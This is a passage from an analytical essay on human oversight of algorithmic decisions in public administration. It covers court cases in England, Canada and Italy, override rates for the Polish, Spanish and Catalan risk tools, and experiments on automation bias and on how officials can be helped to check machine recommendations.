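The difference could matter to Ruth if the agency bought its system after reading the supplier's test results, which came from a city with younger residents. A judge applying the ordinary standard might accept that a reasonable agency could have been satisfied with those results. Under Craig's approach, the judge might ask why nobody had tested the system on people over 80 who live alone. Huq's version is easier for a court to adopt because it doesn't change the standard, but the claimant must still meet the threshold from *Plantagenet Alliance*.

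Butler calls this kind of decision support "augmented" decision-making. Martin can't test a machine-learning model himself, so the duty to inquire into it would have to fall mainly on the agency. One good set of tests might cover thousands of awards, provided the agency repeated them when the system or the applicants changed. Such testing would be useful, but it would not make Martin consider Ruth's case more carefully.

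Several British tools already raise the issue. The Disclosure and Barring Service decides whom to bar from working with children. Illingworth's *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (2026) reports that its caseworkers now see an AI-written summary on top of each referral, for about 1,200 cases a month, and that the service has published no accuracy figure. The service may have measured accuracy without publishing the result, so a claimant would struggle to prove that it never did. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) examines two Home Office tools, one that summarises asylum cases and one that searches policy for officials.

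The ground has one advantage for claimants, because an agency that never tested its system cannot produce a reassuring test report. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision-making* warns councils that they may struggle to defend a decision if they cannot explain the source or quality of an important input. English public bodies also have a duty of candour, which requires them to put the relevant facts before the court. But Ruth must first bring a claim, generally within three months, and she needs some reason for suspicion to do so. LSJ's *The human in the loop* reports that someone in New South Wales had to go to a tribunal to seek the source code of software that calculates social housing rent subsidies.

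### Reasons, and the Canadian visa cases

A claimant who challenges the official's reasons may not have to prove anything about the software. If Ruth wrote that her daughter had moved abroad and Martin's letter says Ruth has family support at home, the letter shows the mistake. English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but many statutes do. Counsel's *Good decision-making* notes that benefit claimants are entitled to a written explanation of any decision they can appeal.

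Canada has the best set of cases. Its immigration officers use Chinook, a tool built on Microsoft Excel that displays information from an applicant's file in columns and offers ready-made reasons for refusal, which the officer can adapt. The immigration department (IRCC) says that Chinook contains no AI and never recommends a decision, and its *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024) denies that the tool makes reviews less thorough. Rulings about such a tool may not apply to one that proposes a refusal, but the applicants make a familiar complaint that an officer signed without properly reading the file.

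An officer in Ankara refused a work permit to Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian who wanted to start a lift and escalator business in Canada, partly because his business plan forecast large profits without evidence of any clients. Haghshenas argued that the decision rested on AI. In *Haghshenas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), Justice Brown of the Federal Court of Canada accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, contrary to the department's description of its Chinook software. He held that this was irrelevant because an officer had made the decision, and that the court had to ask whether the decision was reasonable, "whether or not artificial intelligence was used". Law360 Canada calls the case the leading authority.

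Later applicants did better when they challenged the officer's reasons, as Karas and Asadi (2026) describe in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*. In *Raja*, the applicant lost because he had no evidence that Chinook had caused the officer to overlook anything important. In *Safarian*, the officer's notes were mostly standard phrases, apparently from Chinook. Justice Grammond accepted that standard phrases can be lawful, but set the refusal aside because the reasoning was illogical. In *Khosravi*, he held that an officer had not properly considered a student's detailed study plan. He did not find that Chinook had caused this, but warned that a refusal may be unreasonable if a tool shows the officer only part of the application.

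In *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024), the Federal Court of Canada quashed an officer's refusal to let Fatemah Mehrara study in Canada. Mehrara, who trained as a chemical engineer, wanted to take a management course and then run a production workshop in Iran. Her earlier business had stopped operating during the pandemic. The officer saw no logical progression in this plan and asked why she would study while she had a business to maintain. Justice Battista found that her study plan answered these points and that the officer had not explained why the answers were inadequate.

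The applicant lost every argument about the Chinook software. She claimed that it had fettered the officer's discretion, and tried to calculate how little time the officer could have spent on her application. The department disputed the calculation, and the judge called the claim speculative. Her lawyers also asked the court to stop presuming that officers in Chinook cases have considered all the evidence. The judge kept the presumption, reasoning that an applicant can rebut it by pointing to important evidence the officer failed to discuss.

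The department doesn't keep Chinook records, so the applicant's lawyers in *Mehrara* had not asked for an order to produce them. An applicant in an earlier case, *Ocran*, had faced the same problem, but the judge left the issue open, according to CILA's *Federal Court of Canada jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools*. Justice Battista thought he could decide *Mehrara* without the records by comparing the applicant's evidence with the officer's reasons. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* sums up how much an applicant is entitled to know about the tool as "not much at all". Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* suggests that a 2025 ruling, *Pjetracaj*, may point towards a stricter requirement of "clear evidence" about the use of AI.

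The Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported on a refusal letter to Dr Adé, a biomedical researcher, that described job tasks she had never performed or mentioned. The letter disclosed the use of generative AI and stated that an officer had verified the content. Her lawyer asked how anyone could have read that description and believed it matched his client. Her argument is unusually strong because the error is visible in the letter. If the software had described her job correctly and given plausible reasons for refusing her, she would have had almost no evidence to show a judge, even if the officer had checked just as little.

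### The Italian rule against exclusive reliance

Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, has gone further than the English and Canadian courts by requiring a human contribution to the decision-making process itself. Its rulings on the education ministry's algorithm for assigning schoolteachers to posts arose because some teachers were sent far from home and could not find out why. Nicotra and Varone (2019) describe the underlying doubt about whether the size of a procedure can justify handing it to an impersonal mechanism that cannot assess individual cases.

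In April 2019, in ruling 2270, the court accepted automation for large, standardised procedures. It treated the program's rules as administrative rules, so people must be able to understand them and judges must be able to review them. Officials had to exercise any discretion when they set those rules, because the computer had none. AteneoWeb's *Algoritmi in ambito amministrativo* reports that in December, in ruling 8472, the court held that public bodies should in principle be encouraged to use computerised procedures. The court did not confine these procedures to rule-bound decisions. But it also held that an algorithm must not be the only basis for a decision, so a person must be able to confirm or reject the result.

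The court took this principle from Article 22 of the GDPR and made it part of the general law on algorithmic decisions. The principle would spare Ruth some of the work of proving what Martin thought. If the software accepted only nine hours, the manual would be enough to show that nobody could reject the result. If Martin could reject the result but never did, the principle would help her less, because the court required a contribution "capable" of changing the result, and having a reject button arguably meets that requirement.

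The teachers won because the ministry could not make the algorithm's workings understandable, so the courts did not decide how much checking by an official is enough. Few further cases have clarified the rule, perhaps because Italian public bodies make little use of such systems. Galetta and Pinotti (2023) attribute this low use partly to slow and uneven digitalisation.

### Good reasons from a careless official

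The law on delegation and fettering requires a human to make up their own mind when exercising a discretionary power. An official who merely passes on a computer's answer acts unlawfully, even if the answer is good. But a judge can enforce less than this. Suppose an official, Martin, telephones an applicant, Ruth, thinks for half an hour and awards eleven hours, but writes only "Assessed as needing eleven hours." His colleague spends 36 seconds on a similar file, accepts the recommended nine hours and signs a page of reasons that a language model drafted from the applicant's letter. If both applicants challenged their reasons in court, Martin's decision would be easier to attack because he gave almost no reasons, even though he considered the case more carefully.

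Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, argue that courts could use existing principles to identify when officials defer too readily to a machine. The law has suitable grounds for review, but each depends on evidence that the agency holds. Sales (2025), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, questions how well the methods of judicial review are suited to examining AI in government.

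Judges could improve matters without creating a new ground of review. In *Mehrara*, Justice Battista quoted another judge's warning that an authority which improperly withholds the documents it relied on may make its decisions immune from review. He did not apply that warning to the missing Chinook records. Karas and Asadi report, however, that he remarked that systematically deleting such material may not be best practice, particularly where the tool flags risks. A court could go further and hold the missing records against the agency, much as the Amsterdam judges did with Uber. The care agency would then have a reason to keep its logs, from which Ruth could learn whether Martin opened her letter.

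## How often officials depart from a machine's recommendation

If the agency's logs show that Martin accepted 99 of every 100 proposals last year, he may have stopped checking, or the system may usually be right. Few public bodies publish such figures, and some, like Australia's health department, may not have them. The best-known figures are mostly old and come from three European systems.

### Half a per cent in Poland

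From 2014, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. The program scored answers to 24 questions. It took eight answers from existing records, and a counsellor entered the rest after an interview. About a third of people were assigned the third profile, which gave them access to almost no support, and they had no right of appeal.

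Counsellors could change the profile. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* cites ministry figures from 2015 showing that they did so in 0.58 per cent of all profiling cases, or about one in 170. Yet 49.3 per cent of counsellors had changed a profile at least once. These figures are compatible because each counsellor was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people in 2014, so one round of profiling at that rate would produce one or two changes per counsellor. Many counsellors evidently knew about the option, but few can have used it often.

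The software discouraged counsellors from changing a profile. They had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect, and the screen displayed a warning that the system recorded every change. Accepting the computer's profile required no justification, much as with the Home Office's immigration tool. Counsellors also had little time. In December 2014 the average interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question.

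The low rate also leaves out the discretion counsellors used when entering answers. They chose from 22 reasons why a person had difficulty finding work, and homelessness was not among them. One counsellor chose "too much competition" for a homeless person whose main problem was the lack of an address, and poor self-presentation for someone who was dirty. Such choices could affect the score without being logged as overrides. Some staff also made sure that homeless people ended up in the third profile whatever the program calculated, so a departure from the machine's result can leave the applicant worse off.

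Job centre staff in Poland who distrusted a profiling tool did not reliably override it. According to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), 44 per cent of staff called the tool useless in their everyday work, but many still treated the computer as the ultimate decision-maker. Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the law behind the profiling in 2018, and the government stopped using the tool a year later.

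### Spanish police and Catalan prison staff

Spanish police use a system called VioGén when a woman reports violence by her partner or former partner. Officers fill in a questionnaire, and the program estimates the risk of another attack, which helps determine how much protection she gets. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, states that the risk score remains unaltered 95 per cent of the time, citing a 2014 source. It also states that 95 per cent of police officers chose not to alter the score, but the share of officers who never alter a score can be much lower than the share of scores left unaltered. In Poland, counsellors left more than 99 per cent of profiles unchanged, but only about half of the counsellors had never changed one.

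In the version of VioGén used until 2024, officers could raise the risk level but not lower it, according to Martinez, Garcia and colleagues. An override rate for that version would therefore miss every officer who thought a score was too high. The rule is sensible, because underestimating the risk can be fatal. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) describes what happened to Lobna Hemid in Madrid. VioGén rated her risk as low in 2022, the police accepted the rating, and she went home without further protection. Her husband killed her seven weeks later.

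Her death alone does not show how often officers are wrong to accept a low score. Martínez Garay (2025), in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, concludes that VioGén identifies low risk well, since the vast majority of women rated low risk suffer no further attack. It is weaker at identifying high risk. Many women rated high risk also suffer no further attack, probably in part because the police protected them.

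Spain has since introduced VioGén-2, in October 2024 according to Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy (2025) and in January 2025 according to Martinez and colleagues. In March 2026 the Madrid region's government asked for a review of how the system assesses risk, because three of the last four women killed there had a low-risk rating (Comunidad de Madrid (2026)). Low ratings could still be right nearly every time, because if most women receive one, a tiny proportion of mistakes can account for most of the deaths. Such rare mistakes are also very hard for an officer to catch, since she may read hundreds of low-risk files before she reaches one that she should change.

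Prisons in Catalonia use RisCanvi to rate prisoners' risks, including the risk of reoffending. The ratings inform decisions about parole and temporary leave, and directly affected about 7,713 people as of 2022, according to an Eticas audit reported by Euronews (2024). Staff enter information from interviews, usually every six months, and about a hundred "validators" then decide whether the program's risk level is right. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* quotes an official's estimate that the validators agreed with the algorithm "in 95% of cases, if not more". He did not say how many cases or which years this covered.

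According to an official report from 2014, RisCanvi had given a medium or high rating to 77 per cent of the prisoners who went on to reoffend and a low rating to 57 per cent of those who did not. More than four in five of the prisoners rated medium or high did not reoffend. These figures imply that about 38 of every 100 prisoners received a medium or high rating and did not reoffend. If validators changed five ratings in 100, as estimated, they could have corrected only a small part of these.

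However, a medium rating is not necessarily wrong just because the prisoner stays out of trouble, as a forecast of a 30 per cent chance of rain is not wrong just because the day is dry. Judging whether officials catch enough machine errors first requires a definition of an error. The department has also updated RisCanvi since 2014. According to Ara's *Study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents*, the Catalan government says an external audit it commissioned in 2023 found the tool's predictive capacity robust.

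### What a rate of one per cent can mean

Suppose the care agency's system proposes 10,000 awards in a year, and officials override 1 per cent of them. If 800 proposals were wrong, the 100 overrides corrected at most 12.5 per cent of the errors. If only 100 were wrong, officials may have corrected every error, or they may have missed them all and replaced 100 correct proposals with wrong ones.

| Wrong proposals | Effect of the 100 overrides | Wrong awards afterwards |
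|---|---|---|
| 800 | Corrected 100 errors | 700 |
| 100 | Corrected 100 errors | 0 |
| 100 | Replaced 100 correct proposals with wrong ones | 200 |

A high rate is no better as evidence, because an official could reach 30 per cent by changing awards at random.

To find out which row of the table describes it, the agency has to examine proposals that its officials accepted. It could draw 500 at random from the 9,900 and have experienced assessors decide those cases afresh without seeing the proposed hours. They would find about 35 errors if the first row applies, none if the second does, and about five if the third does. They should also reassess the 100 overrides to learn whether these made the awards better or worse. At an hour each, the 600 assessments would take one person about four months, which is manageable for an agency that makes 10,000 awards.

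The assessors would have to telephone the applicants, though. If they only reread Ruth's form, they would miss her daughter's departure, as the system did, and count nine hours as correct.

### Experiments with planted errors

In an experiment, researchers can decide in advance which recommendations are wrong. Automation bias can lead people to follow a bad recommendation, or to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject advice that is better than one's own judgement. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) notes that both lower the quality of decisions.

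Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants decided on teachers' contracts using a prediction of each teacher's performance and other evidence that could contradict it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904 people, had the same result, but participants were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whatever its source. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence.

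The third experiment involved 1,345 civil servants, who also deferred no more to the algorithm than to the expert and showed no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that selective adherence was absent because a scandal had just made the civil servants more aware of discrimination. Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. It is reassuring that officials may be no more inclined to defer to computers than to people, but this comparison would not detect officials who defer too readily to both.

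The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system that was either fair or discriminatory. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. The fair system reduced gender bias in their choices, but their own prejudices still had an effect. In interviews afterwards, professionals said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, a priority that public officials may not share.

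Language models give fluent reasons for wrong answers. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose. Half the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and the rest received advice without errors. The doctors who were given errors scored 73 per cent, and the others scored 85 per cent. All of them had taken 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The trial was small, but its result is discouraging for the EU AI Act, which requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey had already concluded in a 2010 review that training and instructions do not prevent this bias. The Dutch civil servants may be a partial exception, but they had the lesson of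 a national scandal, which is much stronger than that of a training course.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* examined a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A program showed them a risk score, but a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the program when the score was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They had also heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they could check the score against other information.

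### Does oversight make bad tools acceptable?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 such policies and found two faults. First, people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. Second, the policies therefore legitimise flawed tools. A government can defend a controversial system by pointing to the official who has the last word, and can conveniently blame that official if the tool causes harm.

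RisCanvi illustrates the second fault. AlgorithmWatch found that a prisoner would have great difficulty appealing against its output, because judges consider the decision to be the prison administration's. The validators' involvement therefore makes the algorithm hard to challenge in court, even though they may agree with it 95 per cent of the time.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the system before the agency could use it. He does not propose removing the official.

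The most direct evidence against Green's first point comes from the Allegheny hotline, whose staff did catch errors. In the Polish case, counsellors had five minutes per interview and had to write a justification only when they disagreed with the recommendation. The ministry could have changed those conditions, so the counsellors' record is evidence against that way of organising oversight rather than against human oversight in general. But agencies often buy such tools to save staff time, so they have little reason to pay for careful checking. Green's pessimism may therefore be right in practice, even where it is wrong about what people can do.

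Another objection is that the review Green wants can also become a formality. Canadian departments, for example, score their own systems, and the federal payroll assistant qualified for a reduction in its score by a single point. Green's demand for evidence still holds if the evidence includes a test like the one described above, in which someone counts the errors that officials catch and miss.

### When a person improves the result

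An official who catches the machine's errors can still make the results worse overall by overriding its correct recommendations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better.

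Goh and colleagues (2024) found a large loss of this kind in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Fifty doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, barely more than the 74 per cent scored by those who used conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored about 92 per cent. Language models have improved greatly since then, so when a case is fully described in writing, a person's corrections are now even more likely to be mistakes.

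American judges often see an algorithm's recommendation when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) compared the results of judges' overrides with what the algorithm would have achieved. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these did no better than chance. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm. An agency that measured only the average would conclude that overrides are harmful and miss the chance to learn from the judges who were good at them.

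Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied RisCanvi, reports that it is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient. Prison staff who replaced its ratings with their own might therefore keep more people in prison without making better predictions. Combining human judgment with the tool's predictions seems to work better. In an experiment with a machine-learning version of RisCanvi, people predicted whether former prisoners would return to prison, then revised their predictions after seeing the algorithm's. Their accuracy improved, and people with relevant training did better than workers recruited online.

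Most of these studies examine decisions with a known right answer, such as a diagnosis or whether a defendant returned to court. There is no known right answer for Ruth's hours, so a court or tribunal cannot simply count Martin's overrides as right or wrong. The studies do suggest that he will probably add more errors than he removes if he looks at the same form as the system and relies on his instinct about 81-year-olds. He is likely to help if he telephones Ruth, because he will learn something that even better software could not have extracted from the form.

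### What makes people check better

The EDPS recommends training, a clear interface, expert operators and explanations of the system's decisions. Explanations may help less than expected. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that they made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. An explanation of Ruth's nine hours would make them look carefully considered without mentioning the missing daughter.

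Giving officials more time is more promising. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks increase overreliance, and Eticas mentions a suggestion that Spanish officers are less willing to question VioGén when their workload rises. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi and colleagues (2022) got better results by giving people more time on the cases where the AI was least confident. An agency could do the same cheaply, but it would not have helped Ruth if the system was very confident about the nine hours.

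Requiring officials to give reasons can make them either less or more likely to depart from a recommendation. In Poland, counsellors had to give reasons only when they disagreed, which probably discouraged overrides. In a laboratory experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), people who had to answer for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. This supports asking officials for a reason when they agree as well, although the experiment did not test written reasons. A drop-down menu would not be enough, because officials would soon choose the same reason every time.

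The agency could also hide the nine hours until Martin has entered his own figure. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and other ways of making people think before they accept an AI's advice, with 199 participants. Together, these designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but participants liked them less. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists, those who recorded their own opinion first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, even when it was right. Deciding first makes people more independent, which helps only if their own judgement is good, so it suits deciding Ruth's hours better than calculating her age.

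Finally, the agency could plant errors among the real proposals, because people often miss things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, as airport staff do when they screen bags for weapons. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. Airports insert fake weapons into X-ray images partly for this reason. In later experiments, short bursts of searching with many targets and immediate feedback helped people find the rare ones.

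Reading a care file differs from searching an image, so the agency would have to test whether the method works for its officials. It would also have to choose the errors carefully. Proposing two hours of care for a 90-year-old who cannot leave her bed would test only whether Martin is paying attention. A harder test would be a plausible figure that is wrong because of a change at home mentioned in an attached letter. If he caught nine in ten of the obvious errors but only two in ten of the others, the agency would know that he was checking the numbers but not reading the letters.
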